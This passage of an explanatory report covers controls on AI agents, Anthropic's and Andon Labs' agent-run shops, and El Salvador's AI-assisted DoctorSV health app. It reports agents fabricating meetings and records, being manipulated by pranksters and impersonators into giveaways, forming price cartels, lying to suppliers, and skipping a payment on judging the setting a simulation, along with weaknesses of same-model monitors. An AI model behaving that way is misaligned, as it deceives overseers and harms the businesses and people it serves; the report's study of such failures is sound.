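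Joshi and colleagues have built a prototype that answers in less than 10 milliseconds. It only simulates credential checks, and they have not finished connecting it to the software that companies use to run agents. The prototype records an agent's duty and a deadline, and alerts someone if the deadline passes, but it cannot make the agent fulfil the duty.

Writing the rules correctly is also difficult, as the payments example shows. As printed, it permits payments that the treasury has approved but has no rule permitting ordinary small payments. Because the system refuses anything the rules don't permit, the agent could not pay a £10 invoice without treasury approval. This mistake is easy to make, though it errs on the side of caution. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that writing such policies currently requires people who know both governance and formal logic. They suggest that a language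 model might draft the policies, which would then be formally checked.

### When agents of different organisations deal with each other

All these designs are easiest to apply where one organisation controls every agent, and Kaptein and colleagues limit theirs to that case. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, distinguishes three settings. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents. In the second, agents from several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace. In the third, agents operate on the open internet, where no central authority exists. More of the necessary controls are outside the deployer's reach in each successive setting.

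The biggest change is that a company can no longer undo its agent's mistakes on its own. The furniture maker can correct its own ledger, but if its agent orders 5,000 hinges instead of 500, the supplier may already have shipped them.

Reid and colleagues give an example in which a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through several days of negotiation, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's permission system. Because the agent checked its limit only at the start, it closes the deal above the new limit. The company's only recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

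A second check just before the agent commits would have prevented this, and the buyer can build one on its own. The seller cannot look into the buyer's permission system, so it needs evidence that the buyer's agent has authority for this order at this moment. Joshi and colleagues' named issuers are one way to provide this, if the seller's policy specifies whose signature it accepts. But the buyer will not want to reveal that its agent could have spent $20,000, because the seller would then know how high to push the price. Reid and colleagues point to cryptographic methods that can prove a claim, such as having sufficient funds, without revealing the figure.

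The two agents may also interpret the same words differently. One company could use a "deadline" field for the day the goods leave the warehouse and the other for the day they arrive, and neither system would report an error. Reid and colleagues recommend that participants agree on definitions and that both agents confirm the terms in a fixed format before committing. They also suggest a clearance period, during which either company can withdraw. This delay reduces the speed the companies bought the agents for, so it makes most sense for large orders.

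If two companies dispute what their agents did, each can see only its own agent's logs. Reid and colleagues want a shared system of identities and a common log in which each participant signs its own entries, so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. Signing makes it harder for a company to change its account later, but it does not prove that the account is true.

If company A's agent hires company B's, which hires company C's, A may have no contract with C and no way to monitor it. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor C and send A a signed report, with an independent body certifying B's monitoring. A would then depend on B to report failures in work that B has sold. The certifier would need to test some of C's work directly, because reviewing B's procedures would not reveal omissions in its reports.

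A company that sends a customer's details to another company's agent cannot take them back. One safeguard is to give the sender's own agent only placeholders for names and dates of birth. Separate software inserts the real values when it sends the message, but only those the recipient is allowed to have.

A single buyer can impose few of these shared controls. A marketplace operator could require signed logs, common definitions and clearance periods from everyone who trades there. Nobody can require them across the open internet, so a cautious company would let its agents make binding purchases only in marketplaces where the operator requires these controls.

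## Anthropic's experiment with a shop run by an AI agent

Project Vend came close to testing limits on AI agents in a working business. Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. It worked with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout, so mistakes cost little money.

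### The first shopkeeper

The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and ran the shop for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers, who were Anthropic employees messaging it on Slack. It could search the web, keep notes and change prices at the checkout. It could also send emails, but these only reached Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and posed as the wholesalers it emailed.

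According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, Claudius had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius lost money, which Anthropic showed on a chart without stating a total. The instructions Anthropic printed have a placeholder instead of the starting sum.

Claudius made its steepest loss on metal cubes. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others then asked for them too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

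Customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and even free goods, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training a model to be a helpful assistant makes it too willing to grant requests. Claudius did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

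Claudius also made false claims about itself. On 31 March it described a conversation with a nonexistent "Sarah" at Andon Labs and claimed to have visited the Simpsons' fictional home address to sign a contract. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to email Anthropic's security staff, then wrote notes of a meeting that never happened, in which they explained that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode. An investigator who relied on the agent's notes would have believed the meeting took place, which is a good reason to build an audit trail from other records, as Bain recommends.

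Other agents did no better. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines run by agents in the offices of AI and related companies. The agents ran on six models and made more than $14,000 in total sales. None made a meaningful profit, although Andon Labs' staff stepped in regularly. One agent sold $50 of store credit for $1, and a customer bought a thousand of them, which would have cost the business $49,000. After a customer questioned whether the offer was viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

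Human approval stopped some of the worst mistakes. Pranksters copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went out because a person still had to complete every purchase. Prior approval suits a case like this because a small shop makes few purchases and $5 is obviously the wrong price for a laptop.

### Newer models, better tools and required procedures

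The business did much better in its second phase. Anthropic's December report, *Project Vend* (2025), shows that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, even though the business had added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London.

Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It had not trained either model specifically for shopkeeping. It also changed the tools and instructions, and there was no clear boundary between the phases, so readers cannot tell from its figures how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

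The new tools addressed particular mistakes. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, which made it easier to avoid selling below cost. It also got a customer database, a web browser for comparing suppliers, reminders, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. Anthropic still withheld access to a payment interface so that Claudius had to buy everything through a person.

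Anthropic says required procedures were among the changes that helped most. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its new research tools before replying. Prices and waiting times tended to rise but became more realistic. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters", because checklists save workers from repeating common mistakes. That is plausible, but the checklist depended on the research tools, and Anthropic did not test the two separately.

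### A chief executive that shared its employee's weaknesses

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash. It set sales targets and required reports, and financial decisions needed its approval. After its arrival, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half.

However, Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which can cost more than discounts. Suppose a shop gave 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $15 a month, costing $350 in total. With 80% fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, it would pay $40 plus $450, or $490. Anthropic does not publish the amounts needed to calculate this for Claudius, but it suspects that the business became profitable despite its chief executive.

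Anthropic's explanation is that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. For example, an engineer asked Claudius to agree now on a price for a large purchase of onions in January. Both agents were ready to go ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

This is the correlated failure that Shavit and colleagues warn about. Suppose customers propose 100 bad deals, and Claudius and its manager, Cash, would each wrongly accept 10 of them if they worked alone. If their mistakes are unrelated, only about one deal gets past both. If they both accept the same 10, Cash catches none of Claudius's mistakes, even though it would still reject 90 of the 100 bad deals on its own. Two agents running on the same model are likely to be closer to the second case. Cash also received the requests from Claudius, which was already inclined to grant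 them.

Conversation between agents can make matters worse. Anthropic's staff sometimes found that the pair had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Andon Labs reports that its agents used their most grandiose language with each other, and that in extreme cases they stopped using their tools efficiently. In the Latent Space podcast interview *Reality*, Andon Labs's founders discuss why groups of agents can revert to behaving like helpful assistants. Over several months, Andon Labs never saw an agent overrule or sidestep its chief executive, so disobedience did not cause these problems.

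Customers could interfere with the chain of command, though. During a vote on what to call the new chief executive, staff persuaded Claudius that an employee named Mihir had been elected to the job, and people had to restore Cash to the role. A permission system outside the model, such as Ibrahim and Li's, would prevent customers from changing who is in charge through chat.

A second agent was more useful when it had its own work to do. Clothius, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, made a decent profit on many products. Anthropic partly credits the clear division of labour, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink.

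Andon Labs also uses agents as inspectors, which read short, overlapping stretches of messages and report obvious misconduct as it happens. To save money, Andon Labs does not show them the full history, so they often cannot tell whether an agent is telling the truth. Another model therefore reads much longer stretches afterwards. The design is sensible, but Andon Labs does not say what share of the misconduct either method catches.

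All these results come from one small business whose customers tried to trick the agent for fun. That made the test harsher than running an ordinary shop, but it also distorted the trend. Anthropic's employees grew tired of pressing for discounts, so the agent may have looked firmer partly because fewer people were pushing. When Anthropic handed the agent to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, reporters manipulated it into giving away all its stock and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

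### A shop and a café in 2026

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an agent called Luna. Andon Labs had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna hired the staff and chose the stock of books, candles and games. People helped with the lease and permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

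In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026), a founder of Andon Labs, showed that the shop's bank balance fell from about $100,000 to $66,612 between 4 March and 22 June, partly because of rent. The shop took in $17,194 from 512 sales and spent $15,744 on running the model, or 92 cents for every dollar of revenue, before rent, wages or stock. After four months it was down $62,000, according to a New York Times report summarised in Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. A reporter who visited in September found no customers.

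By June, Luna had used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in turn. The shop did poorly throughout, but a boutique with that rent might also lose money under a human manager, and Andon Labs never expected a profit.

The agent, Luna, approved every staff request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop. It posted one worker's salary in a public channel. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna had issued warnings and arranged training, but it recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, describes this as the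 first known case of an AI manager terminating staff, which makes the agent sound more decisive than it was.

The attendance policy helps explain when written procedures work. Anthropic prompted Claudius to make its checks whenever someone requested a new product, whereas Luna had to remember that its policy existed. A company that wants an agent to follow a rule should have software show the agent the rule when it applies, or enforce the rule directly.

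*On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name, claims that Luna approves some orders without a human and adds that if the store fails, "it's my failure". But Andon Labs holds the lease and formally employs the workers with guaranteed pay (Fortune, 2026), so the company has to answer for what Luna does.

The shop also depended on its agent for basic tasks. Customers pay by calling Luna, which was offline when two doctors tried to buy mugs in June. The employee on duty wasn't allowed to take cash or a card. The doctors spent about two weeks sorting out the purchase by email, and the mugs arrived broken. The shop would have been able to stay open if the employee had had a cash box and permission to use it.

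Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which opened in mid-April, had similar trouble with memory. Its agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, along with canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. A member of Andon Labs' staff explains in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) that Mona forgets old orders once they no longer fit in the text the model can consider at one time.

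The café lost about $6,000 before fixed costs, and Andon Labs replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Results improved modestly, and GPT-5.5 was harder to fool. When a customer claimed to have a 99% discount, Gemini had explained how to get the barista to apply it. But Petersson warned that the comparison wasn't fair, because Gemini had run the café during the unusual demand after the café opened.

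Newer models do not always do better, even under fixed conditions. In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, Opus 4.7 made the most money, while the later Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 made less. Petersson links Opus 4.8's lower earnings to Anthropic removing some training in business skills, though nobody has isolated the cause. Some agents in the simulation also formed price cartels and lied to suppliers, so a high balance does not prove that an agent managed the business well.

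### What a controlled comparison would need

To find out which safeguards work, researchers would need to run several shops with the same model, tools, stock and starting money, and randomly assign each to a different arrangement. Each row below changes one thing from the row above.

| Arrangement | What the change would test |
|---|---|
| Shopkeeper alone | Starting point |
| Shopkeeper with a required checklist | Written procedures |
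| Checklist and a manager on the same model | A second agent |
| Checklist and a manager on a different model | Different blind spots |
| Checklist and a human manager | Human judgement |

The researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as success. The number of discounts is too narrow a measure, as Cash's refunds showed. Better measures are the number of bad deals that go through, the number of good deals the agent refuses, and profit after refunds, credits and the cost of running the models. They should also log every hour of human help, because a shop that relies on staff to fix its problems could otherwise look independent. Each shop would need the same mix of honest customers and pranksters, and none of them should know which arrangement their shop uses.

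Researchers would learn little from small trials. To detect reliably that a safeguard halves the share of bad requests an agent accepts, from 10% to 5%, they would need about 430 bad requests per arrangement, or about 2,150 for all five. In practice they would need more, because requests in one shop affect each other. A customer who gets a discount tells colleagues, who then ask for one too. Spreading the test over many shops would help, but Andon Labs had only seven vending machines in August 2025.

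Replaying real events is a cheaper way to test agents. An agent running one of Andon Labs' radio stations played a Nazi-era marching song at a listener's request. The company then put the same request to several models in 25 trials. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. Researchers could replay the onion contract in the same way, with and without a manager running on a different model.

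A replay has to be realistic, because models can behave differently when they recognise a simulation. In Vending-Bench, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because its customers were simulated. Replays also test only one decision at a time, so they would not reveal whether an agent forgets its attendance policy in the fourth month. Some of the shops would still have to run that long.

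## El Salvador's public health app and Google

At least six parties share responsibility for DoctorSV, El Salvador's public health app, whereas Andon Labs alone was responsible for its San Francisco shop. The app offers free video consultations in which Google's AI assists the doctors. President Nayib Bukele says his government is creating the best health system in the world, while some news reports say he has handed the country's health care to Google.

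### From the Google agreement to two million users

The government and Google Cloud announced a seven-year agreement in the summer of 2023. That September, congress designated Google a strategic partner of the government, according to LatinNews' *El Salvador rolls out new phase of AI-assisted telemedicine project*. Knobloch reports in *DoctorSV*, an article on the German news site Heise, that Bukele's party also required the state to allocate at least $500 million to the alliance. The agreement covers health, education and other public services. Its details are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money pays for DoctorSV or what Google must deliver in return.

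In February 2025 El Salvador passed a law to promote AI. The law created a national AI agency that both promotes and regulates AI projects, according to Infobae's *La ruta de Bukele para consolidar a El Salvador como potencia regional* (2026). An agency that has to promote AI projects is badly placed to halt one, particularly if the president presents it on national television.

DoctorSV opened in November 2025 for minor complaints such as flu, fever and stomach trouble. In April 2026 Bukele announced a second phase for chronic diseases, including diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease. By the app's first anniversary it had more than 2 million registered users and had provided 5.4 million consultations, according to Infobae's *La plataforma Doctor SV triplicó su red médica* (2026), which relies on a television interview with the programme's directors.

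The people who run the programme supplied these figures, but they are at least consistent with each other. The directors say that DoctorSV handled about 5,000 consultations a day at the start and 22,000 to 24,000 a day a year later. Officials gave a total of 1.5 million in mid-April, so the app must have averaged about 18,500 a day from then until the anniversary, which is plausible for a growing service.

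The number of doctors is less certain. *DoctorSV acumuló 5,4 millones de consulta en El Salvador* (Díaz Díaz, 2026) gives the official count as 3,300, while Infobae quotes the director, Manuel Bello, as saying "approximately 3,000" in the same interview. By either count, DoctorSV still depends on thousands of doctors, and its 24,000 consultations a day average seven or eight per doctor, including days off.

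### One patient's route through the app

Suppose a 58-year-old patient, Marta, feels well but has early kidney disease. Only one in ten Salvadorans with kidney disease know that they have it, according to MercoPress' *Bukele bets on Google to build "world's best health system"* (2026). Edgardo von Euw, a physician who works on AI in public health, explained at the April presentation how the second phase is meant to help people like her (summarised in Global Voices, 2026).

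Marta first fills in a questionnaire. The AI assistant looks for risk factors and automatically orders laboratory tests, so she does not need to visit a doctor to get them. A laboratory that works with the programme does the tests for free. When the results arrive, the assistant classifies them for a doctor, who then speaks to Marta by video.

During the call, the software transcribes the conversation and arranges it into a clinical history. It can also point out questions the doctor has not asked, and suggests possible diagnoses. Bello told his interviewers that the doctor decides on the diagnosis and treatment. If the doctor prescribes a medicine, Marta shows a QR code at a pharmacy and pays nothing. Afterwards, the assistant sends her messages, schedules further calls and raises an alert if she appears to have abandoned her treatment.

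| Step | What the software does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Looks for risk factors | Software |
| Laboratory tests | Issues the order | Software |
| Results | Classifies them for the doctor | Doctor, starting from the software's classification |
| Video call | Transcribes, prompts and suggests diagnoses | Doctor |
| Follow-up | Sends messages, schedules calls and raises alerts | Software on when to contact Marta, doctor on her treatment |

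In the video call, the software is a decision aid, but in the laboratory and follow-up steps it acts without a doctor's prior approval. It is unclear whether that makes it an AI agent, because von Euw's description would equally fit a program that follows a fixed rule, such as one that orders a kidney test for everyone over 55 with high blood pressure.

Letting software order a blood test seems reasonable, because an unnecessary test costs little and does almost no harm. The dangerous mistake is failing to test somebody who needs it. If the software wrongly classifies Marta as healthy, no doctor reviews her case, and she has no reason to complain because she feels well.

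Suppose a million people fill in the questionnaire and 100,000 of them have kidney disease. The software orders tests for 80,000 of those with the disease and for 180,000 healthy people. The other 740,000, including 20,000 with the disease, are told they need no test. The programme could detect the problem by testing a random 1,000 of those 740,000, since about 27 of the 1,000 would have the disease. That would cost little compared with the 260,000 tests the software had already ordered.

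### Was the health system handed to Google?

El País' *Bukele cede a la IA de Google la gestión médica* and Knobloch's article both describe a system in which the patient enters symptoms, the software arranges a call and a doctor makes the diagnosis. Yet the El País headline translates as "Bukele cedes medical management to Google's AI", and Knobloch writes that a significant part of the health system's administration is "being handed over".

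At the April presentation, Bukele said that human doctors hold the 30,000 daily appointments with support from AI, but that "AI agents will be doing this separately and in parallel", as MercoPress translates him. The app could handle 30,000 calls a day but was receiving 18,000. By "this" he could mean the tests and reminders for chronic patients, which is the route that Marta takes. He could also mean consultations, in which case he was announcing that AI would eventually see patients without a doctor, a much larger change.

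There is little sign that the larger change has happened. In November 2026, Bello said that the AI listens to the consultation, summarises it and offers possible diagnoses to the doctor (Diario La Página, *Doctor SV apuesta por la inteligencia artificial como herramienta de apoyo*, 2026). That month, officials told visiting health authorities that doctors supervise the AI-assisted functions (Infobae, *El Salvador presentó su modelo de salud ante delegaciones de nueve países*, 2026).

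The headline is wrong about medical decisions but partly right about technology. Paco Cuevas, the lead architect for health at Google Cloud, said at the launch that the platform runs entirely on Google Cloud and that AI is its "heart and brain", according to El Salvador INFO's *Salvadoran Government Unveils DoctorSV, a Free AI-Powered Mobile Platform*. Doctors diagnose Marta, but they use Google's systems to read her history and get suggestions.

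In November 2025, the Greek government and the company Sword Health announced a narrower use of AI in a national health service. They plan to add it to 1566, a telephone line that helps people find the right care. Sword Health's *Sword and Greek Government partner on one of Europe's first national healthcare* (2025) says that the AI will help with triage (sorting callers by need and urgency) and coordination, alongside the people who already answer the phones. The line does not replace a doctor's consultation, so its AI has fewer ways to do harm than DoctorSV's, but it can still do serious harm if it mistakes a heart attack for indigestion. The company's announcement makes promises about waiting times and capacity but reports no results, so it does not show whether the narrower design works better.

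### Who answers to a harmed patient

The parties to DoctorSV have different duties, and several have reasons to point to someone else.

| Party | Its part in DoctorSV | The failure it could best have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Health ministry | Runs the existing public network | A referred patient gets no treatment |
| Hospital El Salvador | Runs the telemedicine project | The service has unsafe procedures |
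| Google | Supplies the cloud and the AI | The AI gives bad suggestions or the system fails |
| CAF, a development bank | Lends $77 million | The money pays for a service that nobody has tested properly |
| DoctorSV's doctors | Diagnose and prescribe | A doctor misses a diagnosis |
| World Real Estate El Salvador | Stores and dispenses medicines | A patient gets the wrong medicine |

Salvadoran law and the contracts determine who would have to pay compensation, but responsibility could be hard to assign in practice. If a doctor misdiagnoses Marta during a call, the doctor is the obvious person to blame, because officials insist that doctors decide. Yet the doctor may have relied on a wrong suggestion from the software, and the programme controls the consultation's length and procedures.

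The doctors may also have little power to object. Díaz Díaz reports in Prensa Latina, Cuba's state news agency, that in October 2026 a Salvadoran health movement relayed complaints from DoctorSV doctors about verbal abuse, shorter breaks and threats not to renew their contracts. If these allegations are true, they weaken the main safeguard, because a doctor who fears losing her contract will hesitate to spend extra time checking a diagnosis that already looks plausible.

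If the software never orders the test that Marta needs, no doctor has made a mistake. Hospital El Salvador should then be accountable to her, because it runs the service and could have tested the questionnaire. Google might owe the hospital something under their contract, but Marta cannot be expected to work out which company's model assessed her answers. It would be sensible for one public body to compensate the patient first and then recover the money from whichever party was at fault. Every harmed patient would then have someone accountable to them, as Shavit and colleagues want.

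It is not obvious which public body that should be. In April, La Prensa Gráfica's *DoctorSV, One More Fragment of the Health System* (2026), an opinion article, criticised the government for placing the new Rosales Hospital in a network that takes instructions from the presidency rather than the health ministry. A patient who moves from the app to a ministry clinic and then to a hospital in the new network may deal with three chains of command.

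Alvarado and Reyes (2026), in *Bukele's Close Friend Wins Contract in A.I. Health Experiment*, published by the Salvadoran news outlet El Faro, report that Hospital El Salvador chose World Real Estate El Salvador, the company behind a pharmacy chain, to store, transport and dispense prescription medicines for the app. The hospital accepted bids for three and a half hours on 24 April and received 14. The contract was signed on 18 May. The company's manager, Erick Vega, is a close friend of the Bukele family and did not respond to El Faro's questions.

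Three and a half hours is very little time to prepare a serious offer for work on this scale, although the fourteen bids suggest some competition and the bidders may have known about the contract beforehand. The personal connection also matters once the company has been chosen, because if it dispensed the wrong medicine, patients would have to rely on officials to penalise a friend of the president.

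CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, is the party least likely to answer to an individual patient. According to Alvarado and Reyes, its loan pays for purchases and for the staff who hold the video calls. That gives CAF the leverage to ask for independent evaluation. But CAF also promotes the app as a model for other countries, and in November 2026 it helped bring health officials from nine of them to see it, so it would find it awkward to publish bad results.

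### Where the 93% comes from

The best-known claim about DoctorSV is that its doctors make the right diagnosis 93% of the time. CAF's *El Salvador launches DoctorSV, a pioneering digital health system in the world* (2025), published at the launch, credits AI with raising "diagnostic assertiveness" (apparently a literal translation of the Spanish for accuracy) to more than 93%, but does not explain how it was measured. A month later, Bukele called the 93% "validated", according to El Salvador in English's *DoctorSV's 93% accuracy positions El Salvador as a global benchmark* (2025).

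In April, Guy Nae, Google Cloud's director for the public sector in Latin America, went further, saying diagnosis used to be almost a coin toss, according to El Diario Web's *Bukele aplicará IA al sistema de salud salvadoreño*. Iván Solano, president of the country's Medical College, replied that believing AI could reach 93% showed ignorance of medicine. He said doctors get 85% to 90% of the way to a diagnosis from the patient's history and a physical examination, and tests confirm what they already suspect.

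Solano's figures cast more doubt on Nae's coin toss comparison than on the 93%. If doctors are right 85% to 90% of the time without AI, then 93% is believable, but the gain is only three to eight percentage points. The comparison is rough because Solano was talking about doctors who can examine the patient, and doctors on a video call may be less accurate without AI because they can't.

Even if the 93% figure is correct, it doesn't show which patients were misdiagnosed. Suppose 80 of every 100 patients have colds or other simple complaints, and doctors correctly diagnose 98% of them but only 73% of the other 20, whose cases are harder. The overall figure would still be 93%. At 24,000 consultations a day, that would mean about 1,680 wrong diagnoses a day, roughly 1,300 of them in the harder cases.

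### The trial and the letter

At the April presentation, the epidemiologist Stella Aslibekyan said that a clinical trial was under way to measure how AI affects the doctors' accuracy. Hospital El Salvador registered the trial as *Pragmatic Randomized Clinical Trial of AI-Assisted Telemedicine to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy* (NCT07406919). The plan is to assign 180 DoctorSV doctors at random to work with the AI assistant switched on or off for about 12 to 16 weeks. Three independent experts, who do not know which doctors had the assistant, will then read the anonymised notes and agree on a reference diagnosis. A doctor's diagnosis will count as correct if it falls in the same clinical group as the reference diagnosis.

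This design could settle the argument about the coin toss, because the doctors without the assistant provide a proper baseline. But the trial cannot be the source of the 93%, because CAF published that figure three months before the trial's listed start. A copy of the registration, *AI Telemedicine Support for Primary Care Physicians in El Salvador*, gives a start date of February 2026 and a planned end in August, and contains no results. It lists the trial as not yet recruiting when the hospital last updated the entry, on 17 February. Registrations often lag behind events, so Aslibekyan may well have been right that the trial had begun by April.

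The plan also has a weakness, because the experts judge the doctor's notes without seeing the patient. Suppose a man with early appendicitis complains of stomach pain. The assistant suggests gastritis, and the doctor asks mostly about meals and heartburn. The resulting notes read like a case of gastritis, so the experts agree, and the trial counts a dangerous mistake as a correct diagnosis. If the doctor had recognised the appendicitis and sent the man to hospital, the trial would not have counted that correct diagnosis, because it excludes patients whom the doctor thinks need immediate care in person.

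The trial also covers only first visits for a limited set of acute complaints, such as respiratory and urinary problems, so it cannot test the programme for chronic diseases, where the software does the most without a doctor. Hospital El Salvador is testing its own service. El País and MercoPress note that the ethics committee said to be supervising the trial has no public profile.

A trial in Kenya used a more demanding measure, the number of patients whose treatment failed within 14 days. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, studied 9,691 patients at 16 primary care facilities, where clinical officers worked with or without help from a language model. The assistance was safe but did not significantly reduce treatment failure, and the researchers concluded that any benefit was probably modest. The Kenyan software and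 staff differ from El Salvador's, so the trial does not prove that DoctorSV's assistant is useless, but it shows why better diagnoses on paper are not enough evidence that patients benefit. DoctorSV could follow its own patients for two weeks in the same way.

Supporters also cite *Nationwide implementation of AI-assisted telemedicine in El Salvador* (Aslibekyan, Cuevas and colleagues, 2026), a letter in The Lancet Regional Health – Americas. They present it as an article in The Lancet, a related journal that is among the most respected in medicine. Global Voices quotes its claim that El Salvador's programme "offers a replicable model" for places with few resources. The letter's 12 authors include von Euw, DoctorSV's director Bello and the Google architect Cuevas. The publisher's record lists it as peer-reviewed, but it is an endorsement by people who built and run the service.

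### The case on access and waiting times

The government's case for DoctorSV is much stronger on access than on accuracy. Before the app, someone with a fever in a remote village might have lost a day's wages travelling to a clinic and waiting. Now a parent can speak to a doctor at 3 a.m. and collect a free prescription. According to the programme's directors, more than 1,000 pharmacies, laboratories and imaging centres take part, and patients can get free mammograms, heart monitoring and MRI scans. The app directs patients to places with shorter queues, and doctors can arrange an ambulance in an emergency.

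Solano concedes that the app solves a patient's immediate problem quickly. Its popularity is also some evidence that it helps, because few people would keep calling a free service that wasted their time. Searching for undiagnosed kidney disease could matter even more than shortening queues. If the software finds thousands of people like Marta, it may do a lot of good even if it misses some, because most such patients would otherwise not have been tested.

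The measurements are weaker than the argument. CAF says that DoctorSV reduces waiting times but doesn't report what they were before and after. The 97% satisfaction rate comes from patients' ratings in the app. Patients can judge whether a doctor was quick and kind, but most cannot tell whether the diagnosis was right.

Bello also said that general medical visits to public clinics had fallen by 11% by March. Patients with minor complaints may have moved to the app, leaving clinics more time for others. Clinics may also have had fewer staff to see patients, because the government had just dismissed thousands of health workers. Comparing clinics that lost many staff with clinics that lost few would help to separate the two explanations.

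### Layoffs and privatisation

The government dismissed more than 7,700 health workers in 2025, including general practitioners, specialists and nurses. Alvarado and Reyes connect the layoffs to spending cuts that the International Monetary Fund prescribed, and describe the DoctorSV app as one of the government's main replacements for the primary care staff. The app only opened that November, so the government cannot have had much evidence that it would cover the work.

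Some 3,000 doctors on video calls, not the AI, have replaced part of what the dismissed staff did. The two groups can't be compared more closely by number because the dismissed staff had many different jobs. A doctor on a video call can treat a sore throat but cannot vaccinate a child, dress a wound or feel a swollen abdomen. Rafael Aguirre, who leads a doctors' union, argues that chronic patients in particular need regular in-person examinations, and that without them doctors may detect complications late.

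According to Global Voices, Solano told the BBC that he does not oppose DoctorSV but thinks it wrong to favour it with money and supplies. Hospitals still lack both, he says, so a patient whom the app refers to one may not get treated there. He also worries that the government is paying for the service with a loan. That concern is fair, because the service's director says it will stay for ever, and the doctors will still need salaries once the $77 million has run out.

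Conadesa, a Salvadoran health campaign, calls the programme disguised privatisation. This is partly right, because private companies run pharmacies and laboratories for the app, and Bukele said at its launch that partnerships between the state and business would cover the costs. But "outsourcing" is more accurate, because patients pay nothing and the state still organises the service. Aguirre similarly calls it a concession, in which care remains public while private companies provide the services. The danger is that the public clinics decline while the contracts grow, until the state has no cheaper way to provide the same care.

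### Data, and whether El Salvador could do without Google

DoctorSV collects medical histories, biometric data and information about people's habits. El País says that Google will have access to Salvadorans' health data. This is true in the sense that Google's computers store and process the data, but the public cannot read the contract that determines whether Google may use it for its own purposes, such as training models. The government could answer much of this criticism by publishing the contract's data clauses, even if it kept the prices secret.

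Distrust of the state is a separate problem, because even a contract that strictly limits Google would not stop the government from misusing patients' data. Franco Giandana, a lawyer at the digital rights organisation Access Now, told El Diario Web that El Salvador has weak data protection and institutions that answer to the executive. Global Voices reports that in 2021 people complained that the government's bitcoin app, Chivo Wallet, had used their personal data without permission, and that hackers broke into government institutions several times in 2024.

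The planned trial would incidentally test how much DoctorSV depends on AI, because half of the 180 doctors are supposed to see patients with the assistant switched off. Those running the programme evidently expect consultations to continue without it, though they would take longer because doctors would have to write their own notes. Staff would also have to take over the automatic test orders and reminders, which could require hundreds of people nationwide.

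Leaving Google Cloud would be far harder. The government would have to move millions of medical records and rebuild the video and prescription systems while keeping the service open. It could not easily send patients back to the clinics, because many of their staff have gone. The contract may give El Salvador a right to its data and help with the move, exit terms like those that matter in the NHS's contract with Palantir. Until the government publishes those terms, patients cannot know how their care would continue if the agreement ended in 2030.

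## The NHS in England and Palantir

England's National Health Service (NHS) has published a redacted version of its contract with Palantir, an American software company, so outsiders can check many of the kinds of terms that El Salvador keeps secret. Palantir supplies the Federated Data Platform, which hospitals use to manage waiting lists, operating theatres, beds and discharges. Critics object to Palantir's work for the Israeli military and American immigration enforcement. They also fear that the NHS will become unable to do without Palantir.

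### A data platform, not an agent

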